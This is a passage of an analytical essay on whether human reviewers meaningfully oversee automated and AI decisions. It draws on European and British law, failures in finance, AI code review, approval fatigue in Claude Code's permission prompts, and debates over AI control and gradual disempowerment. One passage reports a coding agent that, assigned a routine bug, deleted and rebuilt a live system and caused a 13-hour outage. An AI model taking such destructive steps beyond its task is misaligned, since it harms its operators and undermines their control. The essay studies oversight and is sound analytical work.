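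A comment on Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the result depends heavily on the facts about lenders. Züger and colleagues interviewed German bank staff who described ways around a red light, and whose banks combined the outside score with their own data. A bureau could argue that its score doesn't determine the outcome at such a bank. The same score might then count as a decision at one lender and only as information at another, and the bureau may not know how each lender treats it.

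Human intervention at SCHUFA is also an incomplete remedy, because an employee there could correct an error in OQ's data, but only the lender could give her the loan.

### What Uber's reviewers did

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had looked more closely at the reviewers in April 2023. The ride-hailing company Uber had shut several drivers out of its app after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said a specialist team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court wanted evidence of what the team had contributed. Uber hadn't shown, for example, what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had, and the court held that their involvement was little more than a symbolic act.

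The two Dutch courts disagreed mainly about what a company has to prove. A company can easily show that it has a review team, but to show that the team did something, it needs records of what the members read, what they were able to assess and how they reached their conclusions.

In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on the kind of explanation OQ had wanted. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to his or her data, and that a mathematical formula alone was not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which balances the two sides' interests.

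In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Most of the Act's privacy reforms took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

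The Act also made automated decisions easier to justify. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the regulator as describing a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A company must tell people about a significant automated decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. Strict limits remain on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

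A British company therefore gains less from a nominal reviewer than an EU company does. A British lender can usually automate its decisions openly if it provides the safeguards, so pretending that a human reviews them would save it only the cost of providing those safeguards.

The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, sets out what makes involvement meaningful. ("ADM" stands for automated decision-making.) The reviewer should:

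- assess the decision before it takes effect, while she can still change it
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should check every decision, because occasional spot checks would leave some people's cases unchecked. Helping to design the system doesn't count as a check. The company should also record how the reviewer was involved. The ICO planned to finish this guidance in the summer of 2026, and a statutory code of practice should follow in 2027 at the earliest, according to Arnold & Porter.

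The requirement to review every case doesn't fit well with the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, where the best results came from leaving the AI's confident answers alone. A British lender could still leave such answers unreviewed, but it would have to treat those cases as automated decisions and provide the safeguards for them.

The ICO has already applied its standard to recruitment. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers the ICO spoke to thought their software only supported human decisions, but the evidence indicated that they were using it to make solely automated ones. In the ICO's case study, software rates applicants green, amber or red. The manager is trained to review everyone, but she reads the green applications and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, though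 a successful candidate in the same process may have had a real human decision.

This refinement matters because an average review time would hide the problem. A manager who spends ten minutes on each of 20 green applications and three seconds on each of 80 red ones averages just over two minutes per application. That looks respectable, even though she spent only three seconds on each person she rejected.

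A company can also confuse a reviewer who takes part in the decision with one who hears complaints afterwards. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls review after a complaint "human intervention", and offering it doesn't stop the original decision from being automated. This matters when few people complain. If, as Cigna estimated, only 5% of patients would appeal a denial, the other 95% would be left with the software's answer despite their right to human intervention.

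The privacy group EPIC objected that the British rules address an "extremely narrow area", because they apply only when no human is meaningfully involved. An applicant whose lender gives her a meaningful human review loses the special right to contest the result, even if the score weighed heavily in the decision.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

Article 22 protects the person affected by a decision, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 concerns the design of the system and the people who oversee it. Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains that these include systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or set prices for their life and health insurance. Fraud-detection software is exempt, and so are the models that banks and insurers use to calculate their capital requirements. Bond ratings and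 share trading aren't about individuals and fall outside these categories.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current text, the system must allow its overseers to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
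- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each decision. It comes close only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, because two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A bank could therefore let software decide every loan and comply with Article 14, as long as someone competent could monitor, overrule and stop the system. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to each refusal.

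Interpreting the output may be the hardest of these tasks. The 2025 book chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Services* mentions a German company, Kreditech, whose AI system identified a particular font on an applicant's devices as an important predictor of credit risk. An overseer who knows this still can't judge whether the font should count against a given applicant.

These rules will not bind lenders or insurers until 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). An amending law of 8 July 2026, described in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. The amendment did not change the wording of Article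 14. Some insurers may not have to comply with it, because Commission guidelines that were still in draft in July will determine whether their pricing models fall under the Act, according to Hadjistyllis' *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

Article 14 of the AI Act makes the company that develops a system responsible for keeping overseers aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise this because much of the bias comes from workload, training and the working environment, which the bank or insurer using the system controls. Another article requires the bank or insurer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think both companies should be responsible, and they fear that developers will simply display a warning.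 A warning may not be enough, since the 711 that Citigroup's trader received did not prevent the mistaken trade.

They also doubt that a violation would be easy to prove in court. One wrong approval doesn't show automation bias, because careful people also make mistakes and the right answer may be in dispute. They suggest that experts could examine records such as the times of decisions. Seeded cases would also help, since they provide repeated observations with known answers.

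A developer worried about liability could also make overseers trust a system too little, by designing it to warn constantly that its output may be wrong. Overseers would then reject sound recommendations, which would harm the developer's customers and their applicants.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight job they are given. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed tools without fixing them, because a government agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the person who checks it. Green would make the agency justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before it starts using the algorithm.

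The bail and car-loan data support Green's first point well, but it doesn't hold everywhere. The suppliers who used a slider to adjust credit limits did better with more discretion, because they had information about their customers that the model lacked. Green's proposal allows for this, since a lender with similar results could present them as evidence. It would be much harder on an organisation like Cigna, which would have had to show that doctors caught mistakes when they signed off batches of denials.

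The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, largely shares Green's worry. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) warns against using human oversight to justify a defective system, partly because an organisation that relies on reviewers may test its software less. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat the system as if it were deciding alone. The paper gives practical advice and says it does not interpret the law.

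It also gives examples of reviewers whose powers meant little in practice. Polish job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated demands for the repayment of welfare benefits. Many staff sent the demands out without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

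The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024). The overseer needs a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, real freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the job. Lawmakers can write the first three into a rule fairly easily, but the fourth is harder. In an experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from an unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests first.

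### Testing powers or testing effects

A rule can depend on what a reviewer is able to do or on what difference she makes. Under the British rules for the intelligence services, an extreme example of the first kind, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. A Cigna doctor had such an opportunity for 1.2 seconds per claim, so her denials would not count as entirely automated. The ICO's draft guidance sets a much higher standard for a reviewer's powers and also requires her to use them. The SCHUFA judgment is an example of the second kind, because it depends on how often lenders refuse people with low scores.

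These laws didn't cover most of the failures in finance, which either happened in the United States or involved decisions that weren't about individuals. But we can still apply the two approaches to those failures.

| Failure | Could the people involved change the outcome? | What would a test of effects have shown? |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna's batch denials | Formally yes, but without records or time | How many denials a full review would have reversed |
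| naviHealth's forecasts | They could ask for more days, at some risk to their jobs | Stays close to the forecast, whatever staff thought |
| S&P's adjustments to CDO ratings | Yes | A large effect, mostly for the worse |
| Citigroup's $444 billion order | Yes, with one click | Whether traders noticed a planted error |
| Knight's runaway orders | They could disconnect the system, but had no procedure for it | Nothing, as nobody approved the orders |

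None of the first four would have broken a rule that tested only formal powers. If the rule had also included the ICO's conditions, Cigna would clearly have broken it, because its doctors didn't consider the patient's data. naviHealth would probably have broken it too, if an inspector had accepted that staff who fear dismissal lack real discretion.

S&P's committee is the difficult case because it had the authority, expertise and information to depart from the model, and often did. It would have passed any test of its powers, and also a test of effects that only counted its changes. Only the later downgrades showed that those changes had made the ratings worse, and by then investors had bought the bonds. The committee most plausibly failed the last of the four conditions, because S&P's income depended on pleasing the banks.

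A legal minimum for how often reviewers override the model would also be easy to game. A company could meet it by having its reviewers reject a few cases at random, as the second reviewer did in the earlier example, making the decisions worse. The rule would also penalise a careful reviewer who rarely needs to override an accurate model. Regulators would do better to require seeded cases and a full review of a random sample, because a reviewer can't pass those by disagreeing more often.

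It would be best to test the reviewer's powers before a system goes into use, when there are no results to measure, and to test effects afterwards. An inspector could have found out in an afternoon that Cigna's doctors had no files to read. Measuring how many denials were wrong would have taken months, but it would also have caught a doctor who opened every file without understanding any of them.

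A test of the approver would have been irrelevant at Knight. The most relevant of these rules is Article 14's requirement that a person be able to halt the system in a safe state. Knight's staff already had that power but didn't use it in time, so a useful rule would also have to specify who stops the system and when.

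## What do these cases imply for claims that humans oversee AI?

Companies and governments often answer worries about an AI system by saying there is a "human in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase to greenwashing because it sounds reassuring but doesn't specify what the person does. They advise asking what effect the person has on the decisions and whether there is evidence of it. The financial cases suggest asking more specifically what the person sees, how long she has to decide, what effort or penalty disagreeing involves, and how often she changes the result.

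### Code that AI writes and people approve

Programmers usually propose a change to shared software as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before the change is added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of completed changes per engineer within a year. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes. By April 2026 the company had roughly reached its goal, and it attributed about 90% of the changes to AI.

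The number of changes had grown 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews went from about 19% of changes to 84%. Combining the growth with the human shares gives rough counts for every 100 changes the company used to make:

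| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People were therefore doing more substantive reviewing, but the amount of code grew much faster. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers also didn't approve AI-written changes more readily than others. Compared with similar changes by the same author, AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion.

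Someone who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully, and the company's records don't show how long anyone spent. The share of changes that developers later reversed is more informative, and it did not rise. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, or AI made fewer of the mistakes that lead to reversals, or human review had never prevented many of them. The last explanation would resemble Freddie Mac's experience with its second readings of mortgage files.

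He and colleagues reasonably take the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They add that reversals miss many defects, as well as code that works today but will be hard to maintain. A change is also reversed only if somebody notices the fault, and people were now reviewing a smaller share of the changes.

Human reviewers can still find problems that automatic checks miss. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reports that software maintainers would reject many AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's tests. METR thinks better instructions to the models could fix many of these problems, so the gap between what passes the tests and what maintainers accept may not last.

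Human review has declined at more than one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes that used AI, and to 46% even for changes that showed no sign of it.

### Approving an agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user's permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone proves little, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

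The company also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue".

An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People stopped only six that the classifier let through, so in this test, adding human approval to the classifier would have raised the total blocked to 943, a gain of about half a percentage point.

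Anthropic published these figures to justify letting the classifier replace most of the requests. It had a commercial reason to want that result, since customers get more work out of an agent that doesn't keep stopping. The testers also had none of their own data at risk. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which probably made them more careful than usual. Many real users don't see the requests, because a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

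Users of the same product do use their authority when Claude presents a plan for approval, rejecting it 39% of the time. A user may reject a plan because she has changed her mind or dislikes the approach, so this figure doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans. But she can check a plan against what she wants, whereas judging a command takes technical knowledge and interrupts her work. She is like a trader who chooses a strategy and its limits but can't follow each order.

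The user still makes some decisions. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking permission. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Even early in a session, the testers caught only about one dangerous command in six, though someone who sees few requests and knows the system well may do better.

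### Military decisions and model releases

American and Chinese statements in November 2026 supported human control of AI, which according to the American account includes military decisions. Such a principle leaves out important details, such as how long a person spends on each decision and what evidence they see. An officer could satisfy a rule that a human must take part by studying one proposed target for an hour with the original images. She could also satisfy it by confirming a list of 100 targets in the same hour, at 36 seconds each, from summaries that the software wrote.

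An outsider would need to know how long officers spend on each target and what share of proposals they refuse, and would need an independent count of mistakes, to tell these apart. Armed forces have reasons to keep all three secret, and people killed by mistake can't appeal. Planting test cases in exercises could provide some evidence without revealing real operations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that control may decline too subtly for anyone to notice until people have already ceded authority, and it calls for ways to detect the decline earlier.

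An AI company's decision to release a model is more like a bond rating than a loan, because there are few such decisions and experts can examine each one at length. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI added required reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. It also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough.

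These reviewers should have far more information than a user clicking through requests. S&P's committee also had information and expertise, yet its adjustments mostly favoured the clients who paid for the ratings. A reviewer who delays a release costs her employer money. A safety case can also be accurate but omit the main danger, like the compliance report that Knight Capital's chief executive relied on when he signed.

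eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI has paused its most advanced training and uses monitoring that adds 20% to its computing overhead during development. These steps are better evidence than a rulebook that the company will make some sacrifices for safety. But a pause that management supports doesn't show that a reviewer could stop a release that management wants. To judge that, we would need to know how often the advisory group has recommended against a release or for stronger safeguards, and how often the leadership has overruled it.

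### Institutions that keep their human forms

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry from single approvals to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to function. A government depends on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has to keep enough of them content, and they can refuse an order.

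If AI does most of the work, the second reason disappears, and the first weakens too, because people who earn less have less economic influence. Companies and states that keep people in charge may lose out to competitors that don't. This can happen without AI systems conspiring or seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less accountable to them.

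Formal institutions could survive even if AI systems came to make the decisions. Politicians would still vote on laws, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means. Oversight boards would still meet, but they might need more AI to understand what they were overseeing. The British monarch similarly still approves bills after losing the power to decide on them, but that power passed to people whom voters can remove.

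*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that the convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either depend on AI that doesn't do what people want or end with a few people holding the power. Even if nobody earned wages, people would still own the companies and could tax whatever the AI systems earned. The essay's guess is that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It adds that handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI is competent and has the right aims. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, likewise doesn't treat deference as harmful in itself.

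In an online discussion of the paper, also titled *Gradual Disempowerment*, a defender pointed out that shareholders already have little idea what their companies are doing. A critic replied that they get the profits anyway, and asked for a concrete account of how they would lose their purchasing power. In another thread, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a co-author argued that even perfectly loyal AI assistants might not solve collective action problems. For example, rival states in an arms race could each have a brilliant AI diplomat and still fail to agree. The co-author wasn't certain, and said it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter.

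The financial cases mostly support the critics. When loan officers and insurers' doctors lost control, it went to identifiable people, such as Freddie Mac's analysts and the team that wrote Cigna's list, though they were fewer than those they displaced and further from the individual case. Florida's hurricane insurance fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument better. An insurer there had to follow the model because its reinsurers and rating agency did. Many underwriters kept using the higher forecast after the modellers had lowered it, so for a while nobody seemed to be fully in charge of the forecast.

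Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism of the scenario, that its feedback loops only ever make matters worse and that it leaves out conflict and resistance. Finance had plenty of resistance. Australian councils sued a rating agency, Florida's experts were ready to reject a hurricane model, and several states restricted denials by software. But the resistance was slow, since Cigna was using its list by 2014, reporters described it in 2023, and California's new law took effect in 2025.

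*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic way of regaining it. In the financial cases, legislators, judges and managers could still change the arrangements. An unused right to decide may therefore be worth keeping, as long as somebody can still use it.

### How far does the comparison with finance hold?

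People who oversee AI agents face similar workload pressure. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about how to detect AI systems operating outside human control. The paper concludes that as agents prove useful, people check the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give.

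Similar incentives also affect AI oversight. The software company's target counted completed changes, so it reflected the faster output but not the decline in human review. A reviewer who delayed a colleague's work made it harder for the company to meet its target, much as a naviHealth case manager did when she asked for more days of care.

Dependence on a shared system may be worse than it was in finance. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand the changes they were reviewing or to guide their review. Suppose the code's author, the automated reviewer and the human reviewer each miss one fault in ten. If they miss faults independently, one in 1,000 gets past all three. If all three rely on the same model and share its errors, as many as one in ten could get past them. The CDO model had the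 same weakness when it took the agencies' flawed mortgage ratings as inputs.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker. A credit scorecard did one narrow job, stayed the same until someone revised it, and made predictions that could be checked against repayments. Current AI systems change much faster. Three leading models came out during the last eight months of the study by He and colleagues, who couldn't separate the models' effects. A reviewer who has learned where one model tends to go wrong may soon be checking another.

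A scorecard also gave the loan officer only a number, such as Ann's 165 points, which she could weigh against her own knowledge. A language model gives reasons for its recommendation and often determines which options the reviewer sees. Park sees this control over the options as one way for a system to gain real authority. A reviewer who reads a fluent case for one option may never learn of a better one.

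Agents also act in many steps, each of which may look harmless. Bollinger and colleagues describe a December 2025 incident in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, assigned a routine bug, chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient fix, causing a 13-hour outage. Knight Capital's runaway orders are a closer precedent for this than any loan decision.

Finally, the AI may be better at the task than the person checking it. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better, the combination was less accurate than the AI alone, but when the human was better, it was more accurate than the human alone. The car-loan underwriters were also worse than the software, but a lender could discover this by waiting for repayments.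 For new or irreversible decisions, nobody can wait for a comparable record. A reviewer who is worse on average might still be worth having if she catches rare disasters or notices that the system is pursuing the wrong aim, but this would have to be tested separately.

In some ways, AI is easier to check than a mortgage. It can take two years to find out whether a new loan is good, whereas faulty code often fails within days. A bank can't lend to the same applicant twice under different conditions, but a developer can run an agent on the same task 1,000 times and record every step. The developer can also plant a dangerous command in a test session, without harming anyone, to see whether a reviewer notices it. Organisations that use AI therefore have less excuse than lenders did for not knowing whether their reviewers catch mistakes.

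### The cases that became known

Many of these financial cases are known because something went wrong. Courts, regulators and reporters examined Knight, Citigroup, Cigna and the rating agencies after a loss or a complaint. They rarely investigate approval processes that work.

People who know only the cases exposed by scandals can greatly overestimate how common empty approvals are. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 companies have empty approvals and 900 have real ones. Scandals expose 10% of the first group, or 10 companies, and 1% of the second, or 9 companies. Someone who knew only these 19 cases would conclude that about half of all companies have empty approvals, when the true figure is 10%.

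The bias can also run the other way, because approvals given without real review stay hidden when the people they harm never complain. So the cases can show how a person loses control of a decision, but not how often it happens. The randomised car loans, the closure of the New York trading floor and the life insurers' holdouts don't have this selection problem, because they entered the record for reasons other than a failed sign-off.

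The evidence on AI is also selective. He et al. studied a company that was enthusiastic about AI and willing to share its records, and regard its gains in output as an upper bound. Anthropic released its test of human approval when the result supported a change to its product. A company whose reviewers did badly and that had no better system to sell would have had little reason to publish.

### What a credible claim would report

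An insurer that uses AI to decide 100,000 claims a quarter could say that humans oversee the system. Or it could publish figures like these invented ones:

- Staff reviewed 5,000 claims, chosen for their value and for the system's uncertainty, and spent an average of six minutes on each with the full file.
- They changed 400 decisions. Independent experts thought that 340 of the changes were right and 60 were wrong.
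- They caught 60 of 100 planted errors, but only ten of the 30 that required reading the medical notes.
- Experts re-examined a random 1,000 of the 95,000 claims that no person had reviewed, and found 20 wrong decisions.
- Disagreeing with the system took no more steps than agreeing, and no target rewarded agreement.

This statement is less reassuring than a promise of human oversight because it implies about 1,900 wrong decisions a quarter among the claims nobody read. But it also shows that the reviewers corrected a net 280 decisions and need help with medical notes. A regulator could compare these figures with last quarter's or another insurer's.

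Percentages mean little for a model release or a military strike, where there may be few decisions and a single mistake can be disastrous. In these cases, the organisation would have to describe individual decisions, even if only to an inspector with security clearance. It would report what evidence the reviewers asked for and whether they got it, who objected, what changed as a result, and whether anyone whose career didn't depend on the outcome had checked the work. For a system that acts on its own, it would also name the person who can stop it and report how long stopping it took in the last unannounced drill.
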